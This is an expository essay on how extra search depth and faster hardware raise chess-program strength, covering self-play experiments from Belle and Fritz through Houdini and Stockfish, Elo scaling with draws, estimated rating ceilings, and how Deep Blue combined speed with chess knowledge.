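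| Match (plies) | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gain | Elo gain, first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 101 |
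| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply halves as the search gets deeper, from 169 rating points to 84. In the first report, the 95% confidence ranges for the two shallowest matches lie entirely above those for the four deepest. This result was the first statistically sound demonstration of diminishing returns in chess self-play.

Haworth showed that Heinz had been too cautious. Heinz had required that the confidence ranges not overlap at all, which is stricter than necessary when the matches are independent, and had counted each draw as half a win and half a loss, which overstates the error. After correcting both, Haworth was more than 99.9% confident that the winner's score falls from the 6-ply match to the 8-, 10- and 12-ply matches, and from the 7-ply match to the 9- and 11-ply matches. Differences between neighbouring matches are less certain.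 For example, Haworth was only 64 to 68% confident, depending on how draws are treated, that the ninth ply was worth less than the eighth.

The figures for 9 plies against 8 look odd. If the 3,000 games include the 2,500 from the first report, the deeper copy won 44% of those 2,500 and then 340 of the last 500, or 68%. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a jump. But the overall decline doesn't depend on this match.

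Most of the decline comes from draws. The deeper copy lost about as often at 12 plies as at 8, but it won less and drew more. It won about 81% of the decisive games in most of the matches up to 10 plies (85% in the 7-ply match), then 76% and 75% in the last two. Part of the fall in Elo therefore reflects how chess is scored, because a better player has fewer chances to show its advantage when both copies can usually avoid losing. But the last two matches suggest that the advantage itself was also shrinking.

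The result fits part of Junghanns and colleagues' explanation, since the effect is clearest beyond 9 plies, where nobody had looked before. But the gain was already falling at 8 plies, well within the range of the older experiments. Those experiments may have missed it because they had too few games, or because their programs made more mistakes than Fritz at the same depth.

In judging the value of faster hardware, the size of the remaining gain matters as much as its decline. The gains in the seven matches add up to about 890 Elo points between 5 and 12 plies. Self-play may exaggerate this total, but even the twelfth ply clearly made the program stronger. If Fritz's effective branching factor stayed the same throughout, its Elo gain per doubling of speed halved along with its gain per ply. If the branching factor fell with depth, the gain per doubling declined less. Heinz fixed the depth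 and did not report search times, so we can't tell from his results which of these happened.

Heinz's single-ply steps are closer to the question of what hardware is worth than the percentage steps proposed in Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth*. That page includes the objection that a fair test compares 6 plies against 5 with 12 plies against 10, since the deeper copy looks 20% further ahead in both cases. By this standard Fritz shows no diminishing returns, as the eleventh and twelfth plies together added 176 points and the sixth only 159. But with a branching factor of about 2, which the wiki reports for Ed Schröder's program ProDeo, one extra ply doubles the search time and two quadruple it. A given number of doublings in hardware speed adds a roughly fixed number of plies, not a fixed percentage of depth.

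Heinz and Haworth both suggested that the decline might be specific to Fritz. A later hobbyist experiment with another program, Quazar 0.4, suggests it is not. In *Diminishing returns in fixed depth testing revisited*, Ajedrecista ran matches of 2,500 games between copies that again searched one ply apart, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the results. The curve implies that each further ply adds less strength than the one before.

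### Counting changes of mind

Thousands of games at 12 plies took months on the computers of 2000. A faster method is to have a program search each position in a set deeper and deeper and count how often its preferred move changes, since an extra ply can improve play only if it changes the move. Researchers call these "go deep" experiments.

Newborn introduced the method in 1985, using searches by Belle to 11 plies on 447 positions from real games. He found that the rate of changes followed Thompson's self-play results closely, and proposed a formula connecting the two. As Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, give it,

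RI(d + 1) = RI(d) × BC(d + 1) / BC(d)

where RI(d) is the rating gained by going from d − 1 to d plies, and BC(d) is the chance that the best move found at d plies differs from the one found at d − 1. Suppose that a program changes its move in 20% of positions at 8 plies and in 16% at 9. If the eighth ply was worth 200 points, the ninth should be worth 160.

In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn had Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. Between 9 and 14 plies, each new ply changed the program's chosen move in about 15 to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with DarkThought and got similar results, apart from a drop to 13.7% at 14 plies. When he later extended the searches to 16 plies, the rate was still about 15%.

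Newborn's formula implies that if the rate of changes is steady, each ply is worth as much as the one before. But Fritz's gain per ply fell by more than a third between 9 and 12 plies. This is a good reason to distrust the formula, though not a strict contradiction, because the programs were different.

The weakness is that a changed move need not be a better one. Heinz imagined a program that keeps switching between a few good moves without playing any better. Real programs do this to some extent, because two moves may be almost equal and the evaluation can swing depending on whose turn comes last in the search. Even when the new move is better, the count doesn't measure how much better. Finding a checkmate and finding a slightly more active square for a knight each count as one change.

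Heinz therefore counted "fresh ideas" separately. These are moves that the program had not preferred at any earlier depth, and they made up 30 to 50% of the changes. In the rest, the program returned to a move it had preferred and then rejected. Fresh ideas are more likely to reflect something that only the deeper search could find, but they can still be wrong.

Later studies with more positions did find that the chance of a new best move declines with depth. Steenhuisen (2005) ran Crafty to 20 plies, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 opening positions. The chance fell exponentially, and faster in positions nearer the end of the game. The rate of decline also varied with the set of positions, which may explain why the earlier studies, with a few hundred positions each, disagreed.

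Guid and Bratko followed this up by having Crafty and Rybka search more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches to depths of 2 to 12 plies. The journal version of their paper added a third program, Shredder. The rate at which changes tapered off depended on how good the position was for the player to move, on the quality of the program's evaluation function, and to some extent on the phase of the game and the material left on the board. Sadikov and Bratko had earlier studied endgames with few pieces, so that the searches could go extremely deep, and also found that the amount of knowledge in a program affects when diminishing returns set in.

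These findings are evidence against the early extrapolations' assumption that a ply has a fixed value in chess. Results from Hitech and Lotech had already shown that two programs can benefit differently from the same depth. In the go-deep studies, a single program's benefit also varied with the position, so a figure such as 200 points per ply is an average over programs and positions.

### From search depth to human ratings

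Self-play ratings have no fixed relation to the ratings of human players. Diogo Ferreira tried to relate the two in *The Impact of Search Depth on Chess Playing Strength* (2013), using the chess program Houdini 1.5a. He estimated that each extra ply adds about 66 points and that a 20-ply search rates near 2900 on the human scale, about the level of the best human players.

Houdini's gain of 66 points per ply is only a third of Belle's, but each ply took Houdini far less computation because it cut most lines short. With a branching factor of 2, each extra ply would double the computation, so Houdini would gain 66 points per doubling, compared with roughly 90 to 100 for Belle. The programs also differed in strength at the same depth. Ferreira's line puts Houdini at about 2100 with an 8-ply search, while Thompson guessed that Belle, which searched 8 plies in full, played at about 2300. In a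 real game Houdini would have beaten Belle easily, because it would have searched much deeper in the same time.

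## Whether faster hardware stops paying as chess programs get stronger

Heinz's matches with Fritz stopped at 12 plies, and chess programs have become far stronger since. Blass (2026) wrote in a March post on a computer chess forum, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that doubling the speed used to add about 70 Elo points, but that top programs now gain "almost 0 elo points" from it. If that is right, speed no longer limits their strength.

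One reply was that a program that gains nothing from twice the time should lose nothing from half the time, or from half of that, and so on down to no time at all. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, answered that the gain must eventually reach zero in any game, because a program with enough time would solve the game. The two replies are compatible, since doubling the speed can help a lot at low speeds and not at all at very high ones.

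### Doubling the search step by step

Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* measured how much Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of the early 2010s, gained from each doubling of its search. Two copies played each other, one examining twice as many positions per move as the other. After each match, Laskos doubled both numbers and ran another. The fastest matches had about 5,000 games each and the slowest four about 1,000 each.

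| Positions per move | Drawn | Wins per loss for the faster copy | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 16% | 11.0 | 303 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 18% | 9.9 | 280 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 23% | 7.8 | 237 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 27% | 6.6 | 208 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 33% | 5.8 | 179 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | 38% | 5.2 | 156 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 43% | 4.7 | 136 |
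| 512,000 against 256,000 | 47% | 5.4 | 134 |
| 1.0 million against 512,000 | 51% | 4.8 | 115 |
| 2.0 million against 1.0 million | 57% | 4.1 | 93 |
| 4.1 million against 2.0 million | 61% | 3.6 | 79 |
| 8.2 million against 4.1 million | 64% | 4.1 | 78 |
| 16.4 million against 8.2 million | 67% | 3.9 | 68 |

The chess program Komodo 9.3 also gained less with each doubling of thinking time. In the thread *Doubling of time control*, eight successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

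Stockfish 8's playing strength seems to level off much sooner. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) started from 17.5 million positions per move and repeatedly halved the time. Stockfish lost 14 points in the first halving, whereas Houdini had gained 68 at almost the same budget. Stockfish lost 20, 28 and 35 points in the next three halvings, and 335 in the last, which left it about 4,000 positions per move.

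That first match had only 100 games. A gain of 14 points means a score of 52%. When two programs are nearly equal and a share d of their n games are drawn, the standard error of the score is about

√((1 − d) / 4n)

Hippke does not give the number of draws, but fastgm's *Stockfish 8* reports that 85% of 3,000 games between two evenly matched versions of the program were drawn. With that draw rate, the standard error over 100 games is 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% range for the score runs from about 48% to 56%. The slower copy could therefore have been anywhere from 12 rating points stronger to 40 weaker. Measuring the gain to within 5 rating points would take about 2,700 games.

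So the true gain could be 14 points or zero, but it is unlikely to be as large as Houdini's. Averaging the top four halvings gives a better estimate of 24 points per halving, and if each had 100 games, the true average is probably between about 10 and 40. Further down the series, the differences are erratic (108, 67, 53, then 175), even though Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the second half.

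At very small budgets, the gain from each doubling rises before it starts to fall. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, noticed that Stockfish gained more per doubling as its budget rose from 100 positions to several thousand. Laskos pointed out that Stockfish counts positions too coarsely for such small budgets, and repeated the test with Critter 1.6, which counts them exactly. Critter gained 108 points from its first doubling, 404 from the doubling from 800 to 1,600 positions, and 201 from the one that brought it to 51,200. Hippke suggests that nobody tunes programs for budgets this small. Developers mostly test with very fast games, but on modern machines even those allow millions of positions per move.

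### How draws compress the score

As in Heinz's matches with Fritz, a rise in draws can lower the Elo gain even when the extra search improves the moves as much as before.

The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This is a convincing victory, but the winner scores only 58.5%, which converts to 60 rating points. Counting only the decisive games gives 391 points.

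In the Houdini matches, wins per loss fell from 11.0 in the first match to 4.7 in the seventh, so the faster copy's advantage did shrink. From the seventh match to the thirteenth, the Elo gain halved, from 136 to 68, but wins per loss fell only from 4.7 to 3.9, well within the margin of error. Nearly all of the measured decline over those doublings comes from the rise in draws, from 43% to 67%.

In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time*, Hair found an even clearer case in the program Gaviota. As the search limit rose from 2,000 to 128,000 positions per move, the gain per doubling fell from 194 Elo points to 124. With draws excluded, the gain fell only from 265 to 245, and Hair called the decline an artifact.

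Draws should count if the question is how much a faster computer improves a program's results, because a program that can't turn better moves into wins gains less from extra speed. Leaving draws out answers the narrower question of whether the faster copy still beats the slower one in decisive games. Houdini's faster copy won these by about four to one, with no clear sign of decline over the last six doublings.

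### Openings and opponents

Programs at this level draw nearly every game from a balanced opening, so testers often use openings that give one side a clear advantage. Each pair of programs plays every opening twice, swapping colours, so the advantage cancels out if the programs are equally good. A stronger program may win with the better side and draw with the worse one.

The Stockfish project publishes results for both kinds of opening in *Useful data*. In one set of matches, Stockfish 17, released in 2024, had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish 14, from 2021, had the same time, then four times as much, then eight times. Each match consisted of 35,840 pairs of games. The project also reports a "normalized game pair Elo", which ignores tied pairs and compares how many pairs each program won, giving double weight to a pair won 2–0:

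100 × log10((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1.5–0.5) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost 0.5–1.5))

| Time for Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 17's lead in Elo, balanced openings | Lead in Elo, unbalanced openings | Lead in game-pair Elo, balanced | Lead in game-pair Elo, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 72 | 164 | 205 | 221 |
| 4 times | 19 | 88 | 100 | 98 |
| 8 times | 7 | 46 | 48 | 50 |

Doubling Stockfish 14's thinking time from four to eight times the baseline gained it about 12 points from balanced openings and 42 from unbalanced ones. The programs and thinking times were identical, so the difference comes entirely from the openings. On the game-pair scale, the same doubling gained 53 points from balanced openings and 48 from unbalanced ones.

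Blass's "almost 0" is therefore nearly right for ordinary Elo in games of several minutes from balanced openings, but wrong for the other measures. The value of a doubling does fall somewhat with more thinking time, even on the game-pair scale. When the project played the matches with one sixth of the time, the same doubling was worth 61 game-pair points from balanced openings and 57 from unbalanced ones. Six times the thinking time reduced the value by about 15% on this scale. In ordinary Elo from balanced openings, it reduced the value by more than half, from 26 points to 12.

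Longer games can shrink a program's lead on one scale and widen it on another. From balanced openings, Stockfish 17 led by 108 Elo points when both programs had the short time limit and by 72 when both had the longer one. Its game-pair lead rose from 155 to 205. Rating lists that use ordinary Elo mostly show leads shrinking as games get longer. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) for March 2026, Stockfish 18 led Stockfish 11 by 395 points in short games, 244 in long ones and 225 in very long ones.

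Most of these experiments also match a program against a copy of itself, which may distort the gain. Berliner's team suspected this of their matches with Hitech, and the page *time odds matches* calls its self-play ratings "imaginary" for this reason. It reports that Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and then 27 points as its time rose from one second to sixteen. Robert Hyatt, in the thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, thought that such a match could just as easily understate the improvement as overstate it.

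One experiment in *Elo points gain from doubling time* gives a rough check on whether self-play inflated the gains. Laskos had Komodo 5 play Houdini 3 instead of itself. Houdini always took one second per move, while Komodo's time doubled three times, from half a second to four seconds. Komodo gained 107, 93 and 81 points from these doublings. By Laskos's conversion from positions to time, Houdini gained between 115 and 78 points against its copy at roughly the same steps. The comparison mixes two programs, but it shows no sign of much inflation.

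### Whether the moves are already best

A faster search would add very little to Stockfish 15's play in endgames with few pieces. The Stockfish project matched each version against a copy of itself with access to endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with up to six pieces. The tables added about 15 points to versions 6 to 11, but less than 3 to Stockfish 15. The games started from unbalanced openings, so a rise in draws is unlikely to be the main reason the gain shrank.

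Elsewhere, chess programs can still improve. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, won four times as many game pairs as it lost against version 17, and Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many as it lost against version 18. The newer versions could not have won so consistently if the older ones had already been choosing moves that no opponent could punish.

Stronger programs seem to gain less from a small increase in time, even when the openings are unbalanced. In games of five seconds per side plus a small increment, a 20% difference in time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15, which was over 600 points stronger. Each figure has a margin of error of a few points. Versions 7 to 12 gained about the same amount, and the gain fell with version 13.

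Another argument for vanishing returns, which Christopher Whittington made in reply to Blass, is that a program gets fewer chances to change its chosen move as it searches deeper. He pointed out that each round of deepening takes longer than the last, so the number of rounds per second falls toward zero. Each extra second therefore adds less, but each doubling of search time still adds a roughly fixed number of plies.

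### Is there a highest possible rating?

If the gain per doubling keeps falling fast enough, the gains add up to a finite total, which would be the rating of a perfect player. Laskos fitted this curve to the Houdini results:

gain from doubling n = 323 / (0.060 × n^1.59 + 1)

Adding up the gains along the curve gave a perfect program a rating of about 4,870, on a scale where Houdini 3 stood at 3,170. This sum is finite only because the curve's exponent, 1.59, is greater than 1. With an exponent of 1 or less, the rating would rise without limit even as the gains shrank toward zero. Adding one more match to the data lowered the estimate to 4,810. A simpler formula that Laskos had offered as a rule of thumb gives about 4,550, though he warned against using it that far from the data.

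Such estimates depend heavily on the curve chosen. In an older thread, Laskos fitted two curves to the results of matches at successive depths. In one, the gain from each extra ply fell toward zero, and in the other it levelled off at around 100 points. The two curves matched the data almost equally well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91, but at 80 plies the first predicted a gain of 30 points and the second 102.

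Regan, in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), derived a lower ceiling from draws alone. If the best programs of 2014, rated about 3,300, could draw at least one game in five against any opponent, even a perfect player would score no more than 90% against them. That score corresponds to a lead of 382 points, so no rating could exceed 3,700. By late 2022, some lists rated Stockfish above 4,000. This does not refute Regan, because those lists have different player pools, but it shows that a ceiling on one list means little for another.

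In November 2020, Laskos withdrew his general claims about the gain per doubling and the limiting rating, writing in *Doubling of time control* that both depend on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. A perfect player might not have the highest rating. A program that looks up the correct result of every position never loses from a drawn position, but it does not favor moves that are more likely to make an opponent err. An imperfect program that sets traps could win more games against the same opponents.

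Some simpler games have a known limit on playing strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained programs to play Connect Four, which computers can play perfectly. The programs' ratings rose by a constant amount with each doubling of training compute and flattened only near perfect play. Chess has no perfect player to measure against, so a flattening curve doesn't show how far programs are from perfect play.

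### What "diminishing" means on a logarithmic scale

The Elo formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength, γ. Player A's expected score against player B is γA / (γA + γB), and the rating is the logarithm of the strength:

rating = 400 × log10(γ)

Neumann and Gros use this to show that a steady Elo gain per doubling is a power law. Each gain of g points multiplies the strength by 10^(g/400). If every doubling of computing power C adds g points, then

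γ is proportional to C^α, with α = g / (400 × log10(2)) ≈ g / 120

At 120 points per doubling, twice the speed gives twice the strength. At 70 points, each doubling multiplies the strength by about 1.5.

Suppose a program gains 70 Elo points from every doubling of hardware speed and starts level with an opponent that never changes. Its expected score rises from 50% to 60% after one doubling, 69% after two and 77% after three. After ten doublings it is 98.3%, and the eleventh adds about half a percentage point. Each doubling also adds as much computing power as the program already had. The Elo gain per doubling stays constant, but the gain in expected score shrinks, and so does the Elo gain per unit of added computing power, while the program's strength in the Bradley-Terry model grows exponentially with the number of doublings.

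Houdini's returns diminished even when measured in Elo. The first doubling multiplied its strength by 5.7 and the last by 1.5, so α fell from about 2.5 to 0.6. If draws are excluded, each of the later doublings gave about four wins per loss, which is close to a power law with α = 2. If these ratios multiply, three doublings should give 64 wins per loss. When an older version of Stockfish played a copy of itself that had eight times as much time, the copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. That is about 112 wins per loss, which is compatible with 64 because a ratio based on only five losses is imprecise.

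### When extra strength changes nothing

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) draws a general conclusion from this difference between scales. It compares a developer whose computing budget keeps growing with one who spends a fixed amount and benefits only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The gap between the two eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of games won, but it may never close on an unlimited measure, such as Bradley-Terry strength in a game without draws.

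Chess programs may keep improving for many more doublings of hardware speed, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Another doubling is therefore of no use to someone who only wants to beat human players, however much it raises the program's rating. It can still matter in a contest between programs, where a small lead is enough to win. In the 2014 final that Regan describes, Komodo beat Stockfish by 33.5 to 30.5, and only 11 of the 64 games were decisive.

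When programs were still catching up with the human champion, doubling their speed made them much stronger. Hippke's benchmarks for Stockfish 8 imply that, at three minutes a move, a 386 computer from 1989 could examine about 180,000 positions and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 about 1.1 million. Houdini gained about 135 rating points per doubling at 180,000 positions a move and about 90 at 1.1 million. A desktop processor from 2021 could examine about 13 billion, nearly ten doublings beyond the end of Laskos's table.

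## Custom chess hardware from Belle to Deep Blue

In its longer searches against Kasparov in 1997, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second, several hundred times as many as the fastest chess program on a PC. Its builders at first expected speed to be enough to win. By 1997 they no longer thought so, but they never ran the experiment that would have shown whether speed alone explained Deep Blue's victory.

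### Twenty years of faster machines

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle at Bell Labs in 1977 as a special-purpose chess machine connected to a minicomputer. In the early 1980s a later version became the first computer to play at the level of a US national master. In 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, began to fit an improved version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip. The chip could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as the 64 chips in Berliner's Hitech. Hsu and his fellow students built their first machine, ChipTest, around this chip, using parts that cost at most about $1,000. IBM later hired several of them, and their move generators kept Belle's basic design through Deep Blue.

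Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, list the speeds of most of these machines:

| Machine | Chess processors | Positions per second | Rating | Rating pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, early 1980s | 1 | about 160,000 | just over 2200 | US federation |
| ChipTest, 1987 | 1 | 400,000–500,000 | none | – |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 2 | 700,000–750,000 | 2552 | US federation |
| Deep Thought 2, 1991–95 | 14 | 3–5 million | close to 2600 | International |
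| Deep Blue, 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | about 120 points below Kasparov | Six games |
| Deep Blue Jr., 1997 | 24 | 20–30 million | above 2700 | International, from practice games |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | about 2875 | International, from six games |

Deep Thought's rating of 2552 and Deep Thought 2's rating of 2600 come from different rating pools, so the difference between them does not measure how much the machine improved. The full Deep Blue never earned an established rating in either pool because it played only 12 tournament games, all against Kasparov. In 1997 it won two games, drew three and lost one. By the Elo formula, this score corresponds to a rating 58 points above Kasparov's, which was about 2815, but the 95% range for six games runs from about 140 points below his rating to 310 above it.

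### How the 1997 machine chose a move

Deep Blue consisted of 30 IBM processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. A 12-ply search went through three stages:

1. One processor, the master, searched the first four plies in software, which turned one position into about a thousand.
2. All 30 processors searched those positions four plies further, also in software, and the number grew by another factor of a thousand.
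3. The chess chips searched the last four plies, followed by a quiescence search, and returned the scores.

A factor of a thousand over four plies corresponds to an effective branching factor of about 5.6, close to the minimum for exhaustive alpha-beta search in chess. The software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the search depth, so it could apply elaborate rules about which lines to search more deeply without slowing the machine.

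Under the main rule, when a move was clearly better than every alternative, and so more or less forced, the program gave that side a fraction of a ply of credit. Once a side's credit passed two plies, the program extended the search by enough whole plies to bring the credit back down to two or less. It searched one ply deeper with a credit of 2.5, and two plies deeper with 3.25. A single forced move had little effect, but the program could follow a long series of them to a depth of about 40 plies.

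The team adopted this approach after Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper than the machine. It reduced the ordinary search depth by about two plies. Using a linear fit to search times from the 1997 match, Campbell and colleagues estimate that a three-minute search still covered every variation to an average depth of 12.2 plies.

Each chip generated moves with an array of 64 cells, one for each square of the board. The cells signalled every piece's attacks at once, and the circuit picked the most valuable piece to capture, then the least valuable piece that could capture it. This gave alpha-beta search a sensible move order and took almost no time.

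The evaluation function filled about two-thirds of the chip and recognised some 8,000 patterns. A fast part scored the pieces and their squares in one clock cycle. A slow part took 11 cycles to scan the board column by column for features such as pins, pawn structure and king safety. If the fast score was far too high or too low for the slow part to matter, the chip skipped the slow part, so it ran the full evaluation in only about 15% of positions. A position took about 10 cycles on average, which at 40 to 50 nanoseconds a cycle comes to 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

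Deep Blue's chips checked their patterns in parallel, so the designers could add more patterns without the usual loss of speed. Once the factory had made the chips, however, the team could change the weight of a pattern but could not add a new one.

Hsu estimated in 1999 that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. At 200 million positions a second, that amounts to 8 trillion instructions a second. The estimate is very loose. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), written before the chip was finished, gave 2,000 to 3,000 instructions, and Fotland's *Deep Blue chip talk* (1998) reported about 10,000 from a lecture by Hsu. All of these figures count the instructions needed to imitate the chip, which no sensibly designed PC program would have done.

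The chips also spent much of their time idle or on wasted work. Together they could have examined about a billion positions a second, roughly eight times the measured average. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors because the result for one move determines how much of the next move's tree the program can skip. In tests, Campbell and colleagues found that 24 chips searched about 7 times as fast as one in positions full of forcing moves, and 18 times as fast in quiet ones. They estimated that the full machine was 8 to 12% efficient, which makes its 480 chips about 40 to 60 times as fast as one. Going from one chip to 480 therefore gave between five and six doublings of useful speed instead of nearly nine.

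### What the team expected from speed

In 1990 Hsu and colleagues estimated that their planned billion-position machine would play at a level of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's best rating, if the observed relation between speed and strength held. Horgan (1996) asked the team about a similar figure three weeks after their first defeat, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. Murray Campbell replied that readers had misunderstood a graph and overlooked some careful qualifications.

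In a more modest calculation in the 1995 paper, the team put Kasparov 350 points above Deep Thought and added 200 because he had studied the computer's games and could exploit its weaknesses. At 200 points per ply, closing the 550-point gap would take about three more plies. Each extra ply needed six times the speed, so the machine had to be 6^3, or 216, times faster than Deep Thought and search at least 150 million positions a second.

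Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second and won narrowly, so the forecast looks accurate. But 200 points of the forecast gap were for Kasparov's preparation, and they account for a whole ply, or a sixfold increase in speed. The team could also reduce that part of the gap by fixing the machine's weaknesses, which took most of their time before the rematch.

The rule of 200 points for a sixfold speed-up comes from Belle's self-play matches. A more cautious rule would be 200 points for a tenfold speed-up, or 60 per doubling. This fits an older example in the same paper, where Chess 4.5 played more than one class (200 points) better on a computer ten times faster. The table below compares both rules with the machines' actual progress, measured where possible by the change in their rating gap to Kasparov. The gaps come from the team's estimates for the two Deep Thoughts and from match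 scores for Deep Blue. The speeds are averages or midpoints.

| Step | Speed-up | Predicted gain, 200 per sixfold | Predicted gain, 200 per tenfold | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought to Deep Thought 2 | 5.7 | 194 | 151 | about 150 |
| Deep Thought 2 to Deep Blue, 1996 | 19 | 327 | 255 | about 80 |
| Deep Thought 2 to Deep Blue, 1997 | 32 | 385 | 300 | about 260 |
| Deep Blue Jr. to Deep Blue, 1997 | 5 | 181 | 140 | 175 or less |

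The tenfold rule is more accurate overall. Starting from Deep Thought 2's rating of about 2600, it predicts 2900 for the 1997 machine, while the sixfold rule predicts 2985. Hsu calculated a rating of 2875 from the match, but six games are too few to rule out either prediction.

The first three rows also don't isolate the effect of speed. The team rewrote the search software and greatly expanded the evaluation at the same time, so some of the gain came from those changes. If better evaluation contributed anything to the 260 points between Deep Thought 2 and the 1997 machine, speed added less than about 50 points per doubling, well below what Belle gained in self-play. The last row is closer to a fair test of speed, because Deep Blue Jr. was the same machine with fewer chips, but its rating comes from practice games against the grandmasters who were helping to improve it.

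In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson (Ken) oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled his own rough calculation from the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be good enough to compete for the world title, though it might not win. Deep Blue's 12.2 plies fit this forecast closely, but Thompson was speaking eight years after its victory, and he described the calculation as little more than guesswork. He put Belle at about 2300 with 8 plies, so reaching 2800 at 12 or 13 would take only 100 to 125 points per ply. He must have expected gains well below the 200 or more points per ply that he had measured.

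Hsu arrived at a similar depth. According to Fotland's notes, he thought a machine needed a "normalized" depth of 13 plies to beat Kasparov, with Deep Thought at 10 and Deep Thought 2 at 11. The three-ply gap between Deep Thought and the target matches the gap in the 1995 paper, but both forecasts extrapolate from Belle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Deep Blue's 12.2 plies also exclude the two it gave up for its extensions, so its depth is not directly comparable to Belle's.

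The decline Thompson observed beyond 8 plies did not limit later machines. Hsu and colleagues reported in 1995 that Hitech and especially Deep Thought played much better than Belle's curve predicted for their speed. They offered three possible reasons, all consistent with the joint view: Belle's design was not suited to higher speeds, selective search had started working well on faster computers, and a deep search may need different chess knowledge. Campbell, interviewed in Spicer's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), remembered people predicting that progress would slow at a rating of 2200, then 2400, then 2500, and redrawing the curve each time a machine passed the mark.

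### How far speed alone could go

The early machines are good evidence that faster hardware makes a chess computer stronger. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues admitted that Deep Thought's evaluation function was probably worse than those of the best commercial chess computers, which had taken many years to develop. Yet Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 and, according to ICGA's *Deep Thought (Chess)*, had won all five of its games at the 1989 world computer championship.

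Even the Deep Blue of 1996 played with much of its chess knowledge switched off. The final chips arrived about three weeks before the match, and Campbell told Spicer that the team had not yet given any weight to some of the patterns the chips could recognise. Bugs still crashed the software during play, but the machine beat Kasparov in the first game.

After the team lost the match, its manager, C. J. Tan, told Horgan that they could have used a computer with 128 or 512 processors instead of 32 if they had wanted to be certain of winning. Even 512 processors would have been much less than 16 times as fast as 32, because the search divided poorly among processors. Nobody tried it, so we don't know whether it would have been enough. Campbell's version of this idea was to combine the biggest machines with ten grandmasters working for two years.

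Before the rematch, Tan said in Discover's *Deeper Blue?* that raw speed was not enough to beat Kasparov and that he would not bother to make the machine faster. But the team did make it faster. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the rematch, gives IBM's figure of twice the previous year's speed.

### The case for chess knowledge

Campbell and colleagues write that after the 1996 match they considered the machine's search good enough and spent the "vast majority" of their time on the new evaluation function. They left the code that divided the search among processors almost untouched, although they knew it was inefficient. In his slides for a 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu called speed apparently "a necessary condition" but again put chess knowledge first.

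Hsu chose this ranking because grandmasters playing a long match learn from the computer's mistakes and then steer toward positions it misjudges. Deep Thought played at grandmaster level in tournaments, where it met each opponent once, but not in matches. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster on the team, played against the machine almost every day and took back his moves until he found its weaknesses.

This work contributed to both of the games Deep Blue won in 1997. Chess textbooks advise players to put a rook on an open file, a column with no pawns in the way. Benjamin pointed out that lining up the pieces behind a pawn and opening the file at the right moment can be better, so the team added a bonus for positions that kept that option. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critically important in game 2, in which Deep Blue built up its pieces on a closed file while Kasparov could only defend.

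In game 6 Kasparov chose an opening in which White gives up a knight for a pawn and a strong attack. Commercial programs lost as White from this position because they undervalued the attack. They took a second pawn, let the attack fade and were left with less material. The Deep Blue team had raised the weights for king safety before the match, and Deep Blue kept attacking. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that even the 1996 version would probably have lost to Kasparov from that position. This is an informed guess, since he did not mention any games in which the team tried it.

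The team got a more direct test in early 1997, when a bug slowed a single chip to between 7 and 14% of its normal speed. At that speed it examined about as many positions a second as the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. The team played it against two of the best commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu concluded with about 95% confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 rating points stronger. If there were no draws, a program exactly 200 points stronger would win ten games in a row only about 6% of the time, which supports his conclusion.

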